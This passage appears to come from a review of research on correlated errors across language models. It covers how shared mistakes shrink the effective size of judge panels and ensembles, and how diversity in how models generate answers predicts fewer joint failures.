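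Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. By the variance formula for an average, nine such judges are worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The panel was worth about two independent votes when choosing the better of two answers as well, which is the task that reward models learn.

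Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the leading models of mid-2026. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, compared with 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a failure by every model.

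Choosing members from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared true-or-false judgments read from the internal activations of 15 models. For pairs from different families, the correlation between errors was 0.26, compared with 0.36 within families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations it rose slightly. If each model accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, both accept

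p² + r · p(1 − p)

of them. With p = 0.2, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this from 9.8% to 8.2%. Even with no correlation it would be 4%, so accuracy matters as well as variety.

How models construct their answers may be a better guide to their diversity than which family they belong to. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well a file-compression program could compress their answers together, after controlling for length and the characters used. Models whose answers shared less structure were less likely to choose the same wrong option on ten unrelated benchmarks. Five-model ensembles selected for low shared structure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable ensembles selected at random.
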